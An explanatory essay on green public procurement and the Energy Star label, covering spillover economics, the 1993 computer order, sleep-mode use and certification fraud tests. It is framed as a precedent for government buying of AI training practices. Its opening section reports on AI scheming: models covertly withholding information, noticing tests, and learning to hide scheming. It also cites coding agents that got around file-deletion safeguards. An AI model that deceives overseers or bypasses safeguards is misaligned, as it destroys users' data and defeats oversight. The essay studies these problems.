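# Energy Star and green public procurement as precedents for buyer-driven norms in frontier AI

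## How a large buyer can change what other buyers get

Green public procurement is government purchasing of goods, services and building works that requires or rewards lower environmental harm. An agency has to choose the computer that draws less power, or the paper with more recycled fibre, even when a cheaper one is on offer. Governments want the direct saving, but because they are big customers, they also hope the rest of the market will follow. The European Commission, in *Public procurement for a better environment* (2008), put public purchases at 16 percent of the EU's gross domestic product and predicted that green buying would "stimulate the use of green standards in private procurement".

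Three decades of environmental purchasing rules offer some evidence on whether a government can make a costly practice normal across an industry by choosing what it buys. The same question has recently come up for artificial intelligence, where the practice might be a way of training models that makes scheming less likely. The US government already writes contract terms specifically for AI. One set was due to take effect on October 19, 2026, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

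A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's transparency law counts a company as one once it starts training such a model, according to *California SB 53*, a guide by the law firm Nelson Mullins. A training practice is a choice about how the company trains the model, rather than a feature the customer can see in the product. An AI system is scheming when it hides its real aims from its developers while appearing to share theirs. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares this to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and hides the evidence, and so appears both law-abiding and unusually good at the job. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) defines scheming more briefly as covert misalignment and describes a small real case in which coding agents got around safeguards against deleting files, and important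 files were lost.

OpenAI also described a training practice that a government might want to pay for. With Apollo Research, which tests AI models, it trained two of its models to read a short set of written rules against deception and reason about them before acting. In tests unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions (deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task) fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in the model o3. Some of that fall may have come from the model noticing that it was being tested. OpenAI also acknowledged that training against scheming can teach a model to hide it better, and from the outside a model that hides its scheming looks the same as one that has stopped. A customer who tries out the product therefore learns little about whether the developer did this training, or did it well.

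Such practices can require trade-offs. *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a developer that passes up a slight gain in capability because it would make the model's written reasoning much harder to read and therefore check. IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* explains that everyone might benefit if all developers kept that reasoning readable, but each may give it up for fear of losing ground to a rival. Suppliers of greener products have faced similar problems, and purchasing rules are one way governments have tried to solve them.

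### What a purchasing rule does

Purchasing rules can be strict or soft. Marron (2004), in *Greener Public Purchasing as an Environmental Policy Instrument*, lists minimum requirements, such as a level of energy efficiency, alongside price preferences, which let an agency accept a somewhat more expensive bid if it is greener, and set-asides, which reserve some purchases for qualifying suppliers. The European Commission's 2008 paper separates specifications that every bid must meet from award criteria, which earn a bid extra points, and suggests that criteria worth 15 percent or more of the points could count as significant. Green purchasing is still mostly voluntary for EU member states, according to the Commission's *Green Public Procurement* page, though the Commission has been proposing compulsory minimums in laws for particular sectors.

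Few purchasing officials can test products themselves, so purchasing rules often rely on labels. A label, such as Energy Star for energy-efficient equipment, shows that the seller has declared, or a certifier has confirmed, that the product meets a published specification.

A government purchasing rule binds only the government. Any change it causes in what private buyers purchase, or in what suppliers offer them, is a spillover, and officials have hoped to get most of the benefit this way. *LEED Adopters*, an early draft of Simcoe and Toffel's work on green building, puts government purchases at 10 to 15 percent of GDP in most developed countries. A purchasing rule will therefore do little, compared with a regulation on everyone, unless it also affects the other 85 to 90 percent. *Using Government Purchasing Power to Reduce Equipment Standby Power*, by Harris, Bartholomew and colleagues,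 projected that one American purchasing order would save federal agencies about 230 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, and all US consumers nearly 4,000 through spillover, about seventeen times as much.

### Why private buyers might follow

A large buyer might change what other buyers get through supply or through demand, according to *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014), a study of city building rules in California.

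The simplest way a large public order affects supply is by lowering a manufacturer's average cost, which lets it sell to private customers for less. This happens when the manufacturer must spend heavily before selling the first unit, or when its workers get faster with practice. Many military technologies depend on armed forces buying enough of them to bring costs down to a level that civilian customers will pay. A public order can also make a small market big enough for another supplier to enter, and the added competition lowers prices.

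A large public buyer can also help when several parties have to invest at once. A developer planning a green building needs architects and contractors with the right skills, and distributors who stock the materials. They won't invest in training and stock until they see customers. Each side waits for the other, a deadlock economists call excess inertia. A guaranteed public customer can end it, since an architect who trains for a town hall project can then use that skill for other clients. Simcoe and Toffel cite an example from Corts (2010): after governments bought cars that run on either petrol or ethanol, local filling stations supplied more ethanol. Government can also settle which standard everyone should use. The US Department of Agriculture developed its organic certification programme partly because competing private labels had confused farmers and shoppers.

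Sometimes a supplier finds it cheaper to make one version for everyone. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, an article about federal buying of frontier AI, says this happened with Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. In Tillipman's account, vendors found that building accessibility into the product cost less than keeping separate federal and commercial lines, and other large buyers began to demand the same documents that agencies did. The account is plausible but gives no figures for how far the commercial market moved.

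The demand routes change what private buyers want at a given price. More people notice a little-known label once governments name it in public tenders. Buyers who can't check an environmental claim may trust the label more because the government relies on it. Some firms may also follow the government's example, particularly if they already favoured the goal. Simcoe and Toffel expect the awareness and credibility effects to be strongest while the label is still obscure, so a government that adopts an already well-known label should expect less from them.

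### Why they might buy less

Government demand can also reduce private purchases. Marron (1997), in *Buying Green*, argued that the effect on private buyers depends on how unit costs change as output grows. If each additional unit costs more to make than the last, a government order raises the price and private customers buy less, which is known as crowding out. If unit costs fall, private purchases may grow and reinforce the policy.

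Suppose that at a price P, private buyers want 100 − P units of the green version of a product and suppliers make P units. The market clears where 100 − P = P, at a price of 50, with 50 units sold. Now the government, which used to buy 20 units of the ordinary version, switches to the green one. Total demand becomes 120 − P, so the price rises to 60 and suppliers make 60 units. The government buys 20 of them, and private buyers, facing the higher price, buy 40. The government's purchase of 20 green units increases the total sold by only 10, because private buyers buy 10 fewer.

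If a one-unit rise in price cuts private demand by *b* units and raises supply by *d* units, crowding out cancels a share *b*/(*b* + *d*) of the government's order. The share is half in this example because *b* and *d* are both 1. If supply were three times as responsive, the share would be a quarter. If supply could not grow at all, private purchases would fall by the full size of the order.

Suppose instead that suppliers will make any quantity at a unit cost of 50, and that competition keeps the price equal to the cost. Private buyers again buy 50 units before the switch. If the government's order lowers the unit cost to 40, through scale or learning, the price also falls to 40 and private buyers buy 60 units.

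| Case | Price | Private purchases | Government purchases | Total green units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| After, with rising costs | 60 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| After, with unit cost flat at 50 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| After, with unit cost down to 40 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 |

More than one of these rows can apply to the same product over time. A big order may raise the price at first, because a factory can't double its output in a month, but a few years later new plants and suppliers may have pushed the price below where it started. Charlotte Leire and Carl Dalhammar of the IIIEE, an environmental economics institute at Lund University, reviewed the literature and several product cases for the Swedish Competition Authority. They found that the long-term effects of green purchasing, including those on volumes and prices, often differ from the short-term ones.

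Awareness and example can also offset crowding out, but only if their effect is strong. In the rising-cost case, private demand would have to grow from 100 − P to 120 − P just to bring private purchases back to 50, at a price of 70. Private demand might also fall. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that private buyers may come to feel the public sector is already "doing enough" and do less themselves, but they offer no evidence that this happens. They also could not find a clear example of crowding out in green purchasing. The closest was green electricity, where supply responds so little to price that government subsidies went mainly into marketing rather than new generating plants. Economists have since looked for crowding out in the sales of firms that win green contracts.

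A fixed pass mark may also lead suppliers to aim just above it, including some who would have gone further without one. Simcoe and Toffel think this is especially likely when an industry wrote the standard itself to head off tougher regulation.

More green sales do not always mean less harm, either. Marron pointed out that purchasing policies change total production as well as market shares, and that in some circumstances environmental harm increases. In the last row of the table, for example, suppose a green unit does 80 percent of the harm of an ordinary one, and the ten extra private units go to people who would otherwise have bought nothing. The government's switch saves the harm of 4 ordinary units, but the ten new sales add the harm of 8, for a net increase of 4. If those ten buyers had switched from the ordinary version instead, the total saving would have been 6.

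### What counts as evidence of spillover

To show spillover from a green purchasing rule, a researcher has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the rule. Sales of a green product can rise after the rule because of energy prices or new technology, and a government may well adopt the rule just when private buyers are becoming more interested in the same products.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy, so researchers estimate it using a matched control, a city or firm outside the policy that closely resembles one inside it. With figures for both from before and after the policy, they can use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the affected group with the change in the unaffected group. If private green purchases go from 50 to 60 in a city with a rule, and from 50 to 58 in its match without one, the estimated spillover is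 2, which is the rise of 10 minus the 8 that would have come anyway.

The method relies on the strong assumption that, without the rule, green building would have followed the same trend in both cities. A city full of environmentally minded people is more likely to pass a rule and more likely to get private green buildings with or without one, so Simcoe and Toffel matched their cities on environmental preferences as well as size. The effect of a national rule is even harder to measure, because when a federal government changes what all its agencies buy, and manufacturers sell the same models across the country, there may be no unaffected market left to compare with. If contractors who learned the work in one city then sell it in the next, the rule affects the second city too, and the gap between the two understates the effect.

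More governments set targets for green buying than measure its results. The OECD's *Green public procurement* reports a 2024 survey in which 24 of 35 countries had quantitative targets. Of the 29 with performance indicators for their purchasing, only Finland, New Zealand and Norway measured environmental effects. Norway's figures cover the climate footprint of the public sector's own purchases, so they exclude spillover to other buyers. Research on spillover also came late. When Simcoe and Toffel wrote their early draft, they knew of no other work that documented a private response to a public purchasing policy.

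## The 1993 order to buy Energy Star computers

In 1990, computers and their attached equipment used about 40 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in the United States, roughly 5 percent of commercial electricity use. Much of it went to machines that nobody was using. *Energy Star Computers* (Johnson and Zoi, 1992) reported that a typical desktop drew almost as much power idle as it did working, and that people left 30 to 40 percent of computers running overnight and at weekends. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had the same problem in its own offices, where the lights went off automatically when people left but the computers stayed on. Telling staff to turn them off "didn't work very well", the agency's Brian Johnson told the government computing magazine GCN in 1993 (GCN, 2007).

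Laptops already saved their batteries by powering down idle parts and waking them when the user returned. Johnson managed Energy Star, the EPA programme that aimed to bring this feature to desktop computers.

### The voluntary programme

Manufacturers had considered making computers more efficient before and mostly dropped the idea. Johnson and Zoi found that earlier worries about cost and wear on components had faded by 1992, and some companies thought large efficiency gains might save them money. The main obstacle was that customers weren't asking for efficiency. When a product developer at one major manufacturer looked into low-power modes for its mainstream machines, the marketing department advised that they weren't worth the effort. A few customers did want efficient machines but couldn't get them. One company in a skyscraper needed more computers than the building's electrical system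 could carry, found no efficient models on sale, and had the building rewired.

To qualify for Energy Star, a computer had to drop into a "sleep" state drawing 30 watts or less after a period of inactivity. Monitors had a separate 30-watt limit. EPA could have capped the power each model used instead, but Johnson and Zoi thought a cap would favour weaker machines and do nothing about the hours when computers sat idle. EPA also liked the sleep requirement because most manufacturers could meet it very quickly.

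On June 17, 1992, eight companies signed up for Energy Star, including Apple, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard and IBM. Together they accounted for 35 percent of US sales of personal computers and workstations, according to EPA (1992). They agreed to introduce computers with a sleep mode, and in return they could put the Energy Star logo on them, starting about a year later. Nobody had to make or buy these computers. The programme began covering printers in January 1993.

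### Executive Order 12845

President Clinton signed the order on April 21, 1993, as part of a package of environmental measures for Earth Day. Its preamble called the federal government "the largest purchaser of computer equipment in the world" and concluded that it could "greatly accelerate the movement toward energy efficient computer equipment". Officials therefore intended the spillover to the wider market from the start. In his *Remarks on Earth Day* (1993), Clinton also promised to save taxpayers $40 million a year.

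The Clinton administration's order (1993) gave agencies 180 days, until October 18, 1993, to make sure all personal computers, monitors and printers they acquired met the Energy Star requirements. Suppliers had to ship the equipment with the sleep feature switched on. Agencies also had to add the requirement to existing contracts if the contractor agreed and the energy savings would cover any extra cost.

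Agency heads could grant exemptions case by case if qualifying equipment was unavailable or much more expensive, or if the agency's mission or performance needs required other equipment. Each agency had to report its exemptions every year to the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing body. The order created no rights that outsiders could enforce in court, so a supplier who lost a sale to a non-compliant rival had no remedy under it.

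### How far the label spread

The first labelled PCs appeared at the White House in June 1993. In October 1994, EPA (1994) announced that the programme had grown from 150 participating companies to more than 500, but did not date the earlier figure. ENERGY STAR's *Product Retrospective* (2012) counts more than 2,000 qualifying models by the end of 1994, but EPA's buyer's guide, *Purchasing An Energy Star Computer* (1994), already gave that number in July.

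Later estimates of market share come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal laboratory that worked closely with the programme. *Savings Potential of ENERGY STAR Voluntary Labeling Programs* (Webber and Brown) gives figures for 1998, and *2004 Status Report Savings Estimates for the ENERGY STAR Voluntary Labeling Program* (Webber, Brown and McWhinney, 2004) updates some of them.

| Period | Computers | Monitors | Printers | Source |
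|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1993 to June 1994 | over 40% | not given | 85% | EPA |
| 1998 | 80% | 95% | 99% | Webber and Brown |
| March 2004 | 98% | 95% | not given | Webber and colleagues |

*Share of US sales that met the Energy Star specification*

The percentages describe what the machines could do, and many owners never had the sleep feature working. It was also easier for a company to join the program than to convert its product range. By October 1994, participating companies made about 85 percent of US desktop sales, but fewer than half of all computers sold in the year to June 1994 met the specification.

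### The size of the government's order

The government bought about half a million microcomputers a year, or 5 to 10 percent of all computers bought in the United States, according to *Specifying energy efficiency to stimulate the market*, a conference paper from the mid-1990s. The Defense Department made half of those government purchases. A rough check suggests the lower end of the range is more likely. GCN put the number of non-server PCs in government at 1.5 million in 1993, and EPA had estimated 30 to 35 million nationwide a year earlier, so the government owned between 4 and 5 percent of the country's PCs.

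The federal government could have been the world's largest buyer of computers, as the order claimed, with only a small share of the market, because the other buyers were so much smaller. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the government was also the country's largest single purchaser of paper, with only 2 percent of the industry's sales. If a computer manufacturer with a typical mix of buyers had ignored the order, it would still have kept at least 90 percent of its sales.

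The federal share of purchases also gives a minimum for how far the feature spread beyond the federal government. Suppose federal agencies bought 10 percent of the computers sold between July 1993 and June 1994, and every one met the specification. Those machines would make up 10 of the 40 percentage points. Other customers bought the remaining 90 percent of computers and account for the other 30 points, so at least a third of the computers they bought could sleep. With a federal share of 5 percent, the figure is 37 percent. Most of the labelled machines clearly went to buyers the order did not bind, including some state and local governments. It is harder to say whether those buyers got them because of the order.

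### How much the order caused

Berkeley Lab researchers attribute the label's success mainly to the order. Harris and colleagues write that manufacturers "paid little attention" to the label until April 1993. Then, "almost overnight", they scrambled to modify and test their products because they feared losing federal sales and the other buyers they expected to follow. Webber and colleagues wrote that labelled products soon dominated the market "largely due to" the order. In its retrospective, ENERGY STAR also credits the order with significantly increasing supply.

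These writers were well informed. Harris wrote a briefing in 1992 for the federal working group on efficient office equipment. But they were close to the programme, and EPA paid for the 2004 report. The 1998 and 2004 papers use nearly the same sentence about the "sheer size of the federal market" pushing manufacturers to take part, so they should probably count as one opinion. Neither paper supports the claim with sales figures or interviews that separate the order's effect from other causes.

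The claim that manufacturers paid little attention is also hard to reconcile with the dates. Companies with 35 percent of the market had signed up ten months before the order. On May 3, 1993, twelve days after Clinton signed it, *Computerworld* estimated that 70 manufacturers were introducing lower-power machines, according to the McGovern Foundation's *May 3, 1993*. That was too soon for the machines to have been designed in response to the order. The labelled PCs shown at the White House in June arrived on the schedule EPA had given a year earlier for the logo's debut.

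Federal buying could still have had an earlier effect. At the launch in June 1992, EPA said it was already working with other departments to help agencies buy efficient equipment, and Johnson and Zoi expected this work to raise demand. Some of the eight founding companies may have signed with federal customers in mind. If so, comparing the months before and after April 1993 would miss part of the effect of government demand, and would still give the order too much credit for machines already on the way.

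The technology was moving in the same direction. Feibus (1993), in the trade newsletter report *Energy Star PCs Debut*, found the first labelled PCs little different from the models before them and thought the label meant very little. Manufacturers had made small changes to the built-in start-up software and left out some expansion slots so that they could fit a smaller power supply. Some existing computers used less than 30 watts while fully active and would have qualified unchanged.

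Others thought the 30-watt limit was more demanding. *Office Equipment Energy Efficiency*, a 1994 paper by Smith, Harris and Blatt, put a typical PC's power use at about 85 watts without its monitor, whether or not anyone was using it. By that figure, sleeping at 30 watts was a substantial cut. Feibus estimated 30 to 40 watts for most machines without network cards or modems. Both accounts agree that the means to meet the limit were available, and Feibus expected more by the autumn, when several chip makers would start selling desktop components with built-in laptop-style power management.

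Feibus credited the Energy Star programme with encouraging those components. Smith and colleagues also named the programme as the main reason power management reached desktops, but mentioned the federal purchasing requirement only in passing. Harris was an author of both that paper and the later account, which describes an overnight rush in April 1993 and gives the order a much larger role.

Other countries were also pushing manufacturers. In 1992, Sweden's technology agency had published a standard for monitors that was stricter than EPA's, requiring less than 30 watts after an hour and less than 8 watts after another 70 minutes. By late 1993, six manufacturers with a quarter of the Swedish market offered monitors that complied. Switzerland had introduced labels for printers, copiers and fax machines, and Denmark had passed a law that allowed mandatory standards. Since the large manufacturers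 sold in many countries, some of this pressure would have affected American products even without the federal order.

Printers are another reason for doubt. The order covered printers and computers in the same words and with the same deadline, yet in the year to June 1994, 85 percent of printers met the specification, compared with just over 40 percent of computers. Something other than the order must explain the gap. Many printers may already have complied. In Johnson and Zoi's figures, a laser printer drew about 100 watts on standby, and Smith and colleagues said that an inkjet used 20 to 25 percent of the power of a comparable laser. If that ratio also held on standby, an inkjet would have drawn about 20 to 25 watts and met the 30-watt limit without modification.

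As with other national purchasing rules, there was no unaffected market to serve as a control, and Berkeley Lab's estimates of energy savings don't solve this problem. Webber and colleagues divided sales of qualifying products into those "due to the program" and those that would have happened anyway, but they forecast the second group from past efficiency trends. Koomey, Piette and colleagues (1996) likewise compared Energy Star with their own business-as-usual scenario when they projected savings of almost $1 billion a year from 2000. Both estimates cover the whole programme, so even a perfect forecast would not show how much the purchasing order added to the label's effect.

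Smith and colleagues had asked at the time for better evidence on what fraction of products sold was efficient, who was buying them and why. Without that evidence, the most defensible reading is that the order sped up a change that had already begun, and brought in companies that would otherwise have waited. It may have brought the change forward by several years or only a few months.

### Why there was no separate federal model

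E Magazine's *The Coming of Green Computers*, published within about a year of the order, reported that more than 75 companies were already selling Energy Star products, "in many cases entire lines of them". A manufacturer could have complied by building one model for the government that slept when idle and leaving the rest of its range unchanged. No manufacturer's internal calculations have come to light, so the reasons many went further have to be inferred.

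In an example with invented numbers, a company sells a million computers a year, 50,000 of them to federal agencies. The sleep feature costs $1 per machine, and a separate federal line would cost $2 million a year in extra design, testing and stock. Adding the feature to every computer would cost $1 million a year, and adding it only to federal computers would cost $2.05 million, so the company does better by changing them all. If the feature cost $50 per machine, changing every computer would cost $50 million and changing only the federal ones would cost $4.5 million, so private customers would keep getting the old model.

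More generally, suppose the company sells *N* machines, a share *s* of them to the government, and a separate line costs *F*. Changing the whole range is then cheaper whenever the feature costs less than *F*/(*N*(1 − *s*)) per machine. In the example, this threshold is about $2.11, and doubling the government's share to 10 percent raises it only to $2.22. A larger government share gives the company more reason to comply but hardly affects whether private customers get the feature too. That depends mostly on how much the feature costs and how hard it is to run two product lines.

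In 1993, the Energy Star feature was very cheap to add to computers. EPA told customers in its buyer's guide that Energy Star models came "at no additional cost", and Webber and Brown later found that labelled computers and monitors cost no more than others. They expected 85 to 95 percent of computers and monitors to qualify by 2010. For heating equipment, where efficiency added substantially to the price, the programme's targets for the same year ranged from 10 percent for boilers to about 40 percent for gas furnaces, on top of efficient sales that would have happened anyway. Feibus wrote that PC makers were competing so fiercely that it would be "ludicrous" to expect them to add any feature that raised the price, and praised EPA for not asking them to.

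A separate federal line would also have been unusually awkward because the government bought many kinds of computer. Government Executive's *Agencies Paying for PC Power* (1998) quotes a manufacturer saying that there was "no typical configuration", and many vendors said that federal purchases reflected their entire range. To serve agencies separately, a company would have had to duplicate most of its catalogue. These interviews date from five years after the order, when agencies had moved closer to commercial buying habits. But the earlier difference that vendors described was mainly that government orders ran six to nine months behind the commercial market.

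Manufacturers also bought their parts from the same suppliers. Feibus listed seven chip makers with forthcoming power-managing desktop components, and none of them had much reason to make a version just for federal PCs. Monitors needed even more coordination, because most could not power down by themselves. In June 1993 an industry standards body introduced a common signal that a computer could use to power down its monitor. The signal added almost nothing to manufacturing costs, but it worked only if both the computer and the monitor supported it. A manufacturer that put it in every machine could sell any of its computers with any compatible monitor.

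The change also took little away from private customers. Some of the first models had fewer expansion slots, and sleeping computers could cause trouble on office networks, but anyone who disliked the sleep feature could turn it off. Some manufacturers shipped machines with it disabled because new owners might think the computer had broken when the screen went dark. A company could therefore satisfy the government without forcing the feature on its other customers.

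## What the Energy Star label did not guarantee

By 2004, nearly every computer sold in the United States qualified for Energy Star, but the label certified only that a computer could enter sleep mode. The feature saved electricity only if the computer actually went to sleep when its owner would otherwise have left it running at full power.

### Computers that stayed awake

In *PC and Monitor Night Status*, Nordman, Meier and Piette compiled 17 studies of office computers, with data from the 1990s. The original researchers had walked through offices after hours, metered the equipment, or asked the staff. In the early studies, the sleep feature worked in at most 25 percent of Energy Star PCs. Later studies found higher rates, and the review's best estimate was that the feature worked in 35 percent of Energy Star computers and 65 percent of Energy Star monitors.

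The reviewers called their estimates a matter of judgement, and the results of individual studies varied widely. The audit with the most Energy Star computers covered 697 of them, and 44 percent of those left on overnight had gone to sleep. A 1995 MIT study of more than 350 Energy Star machines found a rate of zero. In one small audit, about half the machines had the sleep feature enabled, but it worked in only a quarter of the Energy Star computers. Windows NT 4.0, a common office operating system at the time, could not put computers or monitors to sleep without extra software.

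In 2003, Roberson, Webber and colleagues at Berkeley Lab surveyed offices, schools and health care buildings in California, Georgia and Pennsylvania on evenings and weekends (*After-hours Power Status of Office Equipment*, 2004). It can be hard to tell whether a computer with a dark screen is awake, so they clamped a meter around the power cord and checked whether the current changed when they touched the mouse. Of 1,453 desktops, 524 were off, 869 were fully on and 60 were asleep. Only 6 percent of the desktops that nobody had switched off were sleeping, and nearly all of those were in a single health care building. Of the monitors that nobody had switched off, 71 to 75 percent were asleep, depending on the type of screen. The sample did not represent American offices in general, but the team's previous survey, in 2000, had found almost the same rate for computers.

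Monitors did better partly because an Energy Star monitor goes to sleep either when the computer sends it a command or when the picture signal stops, for instance because someone has switched the computer off. Roberson and colleagues found that 98 percent of monitors left on beside a switched-off desktop were asleep, compared with 53 percent when the desktop was still running and the monitor depended on the command.

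IT managers were more willing to let monitors sleep than computers, partly because a sleeping monitor doesn't interrupt anything, while some people need their office computer awake to log in remotely. EPA focused on monitors in a campaign starting in 2001, and gave away software that let network administrators change the sleep settings from a central server. In less than four years, the campaign led organisations to turn on sleep in 6.4 million monitors.

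Monitors also accounted for most of the potential savings. In an example from Nordman and colleagues, a monitor draws 90 watts awake and 5 asleep, while a computer draws 45 awake and 25 asleep. Sleep therefore saves 85 watts on the monitor and 20 on the computer. Low rates for computers wasted less energy than one might expect, at least while monitors still drew that much power.

The 1993 order covered the equipment agencies bought. In 2007, President Bush also ordered agencies to use the sleep features on their computers and monitors. According to EPA's 2012 figures, sleep was enabled on about 95 percent of office monitors nationwide but only 25 percent of office desktops.

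A later Californian study suggests that many users did not know the feature was off. For *The Power Management User Interface Study*, Pixley, Kunrath and colleagues (2021) installed monitoring software on 407 university staff desktops. At the start, 13 percent of the computers and 83 percent of the displays had sleep turned on. 56 percent of the users said their computer went to sleep automatically, but only about a fifth of those users were right. Manufacturers now ship most computers with sleep turned on, so in many cases someone must have turned it off. Everyone in the study controlled their own settings, so the results are a poor guide to companies where an IT department controls them.

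| Source | Period | Desktops | Monitors | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordman and colleagues | 1990s | 35% | 65% | Energy Star models with sleep on and working (estimate) |
| Roberson and colleagues | 2003 | 6% | 71–75% | Equipment asleep, among units not switched off |
| EPA | about 2012 | 25% | 95% | US office equipment with sleep turned on (estimate) |
| Pixley and colleagues | 2017–18 | 13% | 83% | Equipment with sleep turned on, at one university |

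The figures count different things in different places, so they don't show a trend for desktops. In every row, though, monitors are far ahead.

### Certificates for invented products

Until 2011, Energy Star mostly accepted manufacturers' claims without checking them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested this system undercover and reported the results in *Energy Star Program* (2010). Its investigators invented four manufacturers, using only websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks and could download the logo before they had an approved product. The investigators then submitted 20 invented products. The programme certified 15, rejected two and had not responded on the other three when the investigation ended.

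One of the 15 was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. EPA officials said probably nobody had read the description, because an automated system handled the application and the energy figures were plausible. The programme also certified a room air cleaner whose picture on the company's website showed a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it. A computer monitor, one of the first kinds of product Energy Star covered, was approved within 30 minutes. The figures for a dehumidifier were 20 percent better than those of any approved rival, so officials asked the company to confirm them, then accepted an email saying they were correct.

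The certificates could help a firm win sales. Federal agencies had to buy products with the label or a similar federal designation, and real companies contacted two of the invented firms because they wanted to buy from them.

Only four of the 20 products needed independent confirmation. For a ventilating fan, officials contacted the testing body named in the application, learned that it had never tested the fan, and rejected the product. A similar check stopped a light bulb. The air cleaner needed a file number from a safety laboratory, but when the investigators left it blank, officials accepted another email instead. The fourth product, a string of decorative lights, never got an answer. Outside testing therefore worked as a safeguard only when officials checked with the tester rather than the applicant.

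GAO showed that a dishonest firm could get the label, but it did not establish how many had done so. It also did not examine the checks on products already in shops. EPA and the Department of Energy (DOE), which ran the programme together, said they relied on these checks and on manufacturers testing their competitors' products. Competitors had complained about some LG refrigerators, and DOE later ordered the company to remove the label from them.

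Official testing was sparse, however. EPA tested no labelled products from 1992 to 2001 and only 244 models from 2002 to 2009, according to GAO's *Energy Star* (2011). By 2009 the programme covered more than 40,000 models. DOE began its own tests in 2010. With over 40 percent of them complete, 16 percent of refrigerators, 18 percent of clothes washers and 29 percent of room air conditioners had failed the first round, according to Microgrid Knowledge's *Energy Star failings*. DOE planned to follow these failures with a second test.

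### Independent certification after 2011

EPA and DOE had agreed in September 2009 to require laboratory testing, so the undercover test was not the only reason for reform. Since January 1, 2011, new products have needed third-party certification. A laboratory recognised by EPA tests the product, and a certification body independent of the seller reviews the results to confirm that the product meets the standard before the manufacturer can use the label. Separate accreditation bodies check that the laboratory and the certification body are competent.

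Certification bodies also retest some labelled models every year. EPA's *ENERGY STAR Verification Testing by Product Category* lists a minimum of 10 percent of models in categories such as boilers and ceiling fans. EPA can nominate up to half of the models to be tested, and the certification body picks the rest at random. It takes the test units from shops or warehouses where it can, and the manufacturer may not choose them. If a model fails, the manufacturer can dispute the result, but otherwise has to stop using the label on it.

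Most products have passed these later checks. The compliance rate was 93 percent in 2012 (Contracting Business, *AHRI's EPA Energy Star Compliance Rate Reaches 97%*, 2013) and 94 percent in 2023 (EPA, *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products*, 2024). But the number of tests has fallen, from 2,070 products in 2014 (ENERGY STAR, 2015) to 1,218 models in 2023.

Failures were concentrated in lighting. Lamps, light fittings and decorative light strings made up 11 percent of the models tested in 2023 but 45 of the 74 that EPA disqualified that year. The 74 included only one computer and one display. Some of the 74 may have failed tests in earlier years. In response to an earlier run of bad compact fluorescent bulbs, EPA began requiring extra tests of other models from the same manufacturers in 2013. The disqualification rate then fell "meaningfully", according to ENERGY STAR.

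Certification is not the only possible reason for the difference between these results and DOE's high failure rates in 2010. The two sets of tests covered different products, and DOE's figures came from an unfinished first round. But the recent figures may make the market look worse than it is, because testers partly target models they already suspect.

Independent testing also made the label more expensive to obtain. Some manufacturers told GAO that they might participate less in the programme because of the cost. EPA did not track how many companies left when the new rules took effect.

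### Refrigerators built to the pass mark

Simcoe and Toffel's worry that suppliers will aim just above fixed pass marks fits the American refrigerator market well. Federal law limits each refrigerator's electricity use based on features such as its size, the position of its freezer and whether it has an ice maker. Until January 2004, a model had to use at least 10 percent less than its limit to earn the label. The requirement then rose to 15 percent, and to 20 percent in April 2008. For example, a refrigerator with a limit of 600 kilowatt-hours a year could use at most 540 to earn the label, then 510, then 480.

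In *Bunching with the Stars*, Houde (2022) matched federal records of the models on the market from 2003 to 2011 with efficiency data from California and EPA, then plotted how far each model's electricity use fell below its legal limit. The models formed two clusters, one right at the limit and one right at the Energy Star threshold. Few went much further than the label required, except when EPA had announced a stricter threshold.

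When EPA raised the threshold in April 2008 from 15 to 20 percent better than the legal limit, the upper cluster moved with it. This is the best evidence that manufacturers were aiming at the label. If 15 percent had simply been the most they could achieve at a reasonable cost, the cluster would not have shifted on EPA's timetable. Of 2,752 models at one large retailer, 1,193 (43 percent) lost their certification that April because they beat the legal limit by at least 15 percent but by less than 20.

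The label gave manufacturers a reason to meet the efficiency threshold but no reason to exceed it. Houde estimated that the label raised a refrigerator's price by 1 to 6 percent. One estimate used difference-in-differences to compare models that lost the label in 2008 with models whose status did not change. In the example above, models using 480 or 400 kilowatt-hours could both earn this price premium, but a model using 490 could not.

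The clustering does not prove that the label held efficiency back. Without the label, some models at the threshold would have used more electricity and others might have used less, and the plot cannot show which. The share of models that only just met the legal limit tended to shrink over time, while the cluster at the label's threshold grew. Models that met the 2008 threshold used an average of 504 kilowatt-hours a year, compared with 615 for models that never qualified, even though the qualifying models were slightly larger.

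American refrigerators carry a compulsory label with detailed energy costs. Houde (2018), in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*, found that the simpler Energy Star mark may help some buyers pay attention to energy but may lead others to ignore the more accurate figures. Houde also argues that Energy Star discourages very efficient models when enough buyers look only for the mark.

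EPA's main remedy has been to raise the threshold. Under the 2009 agreement with DOE, EPA reviews appliance standards at least every three years, or when about 35 percent of the units shipped in a category qualify. In an example from GAO, EPA calculated that more than 87 percent of standard dishwasher models would meet a specification due in July 2011, so it wrote a replacement that only 21 percent were likely to meet. In 2011 EPA also began a pilot award for the most efficient labelled products, which gave manufacturers a reason to exceed the ordinary threshold. Many companies objected that having two classes of Energy Star product might devalue the basic label.

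### What each kind of check can establish

Laboratory tests predict the energy use of refrigerators much better than that of computers. A refrigerator runs all day and has no sleep setting for its owner to turn off, so its energy use in a kitchen is close to what the test measured. A computer can pass the same kind of test and then never sleep in an office. The 2011 certification reform did not change this, because the new tests covered products, not how people used them.

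| | Computer | Refrigerator | Check that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified property | Can sleep at low power | Uses less electricity than the legal limit by a set percentage | Laboratory test |
| Use | Sleeps when idle | Runs continuously | Visit or monitoring software |
| Final benefit | Electricity saved | Electricity saved | Measured consumption, with a comparison group |

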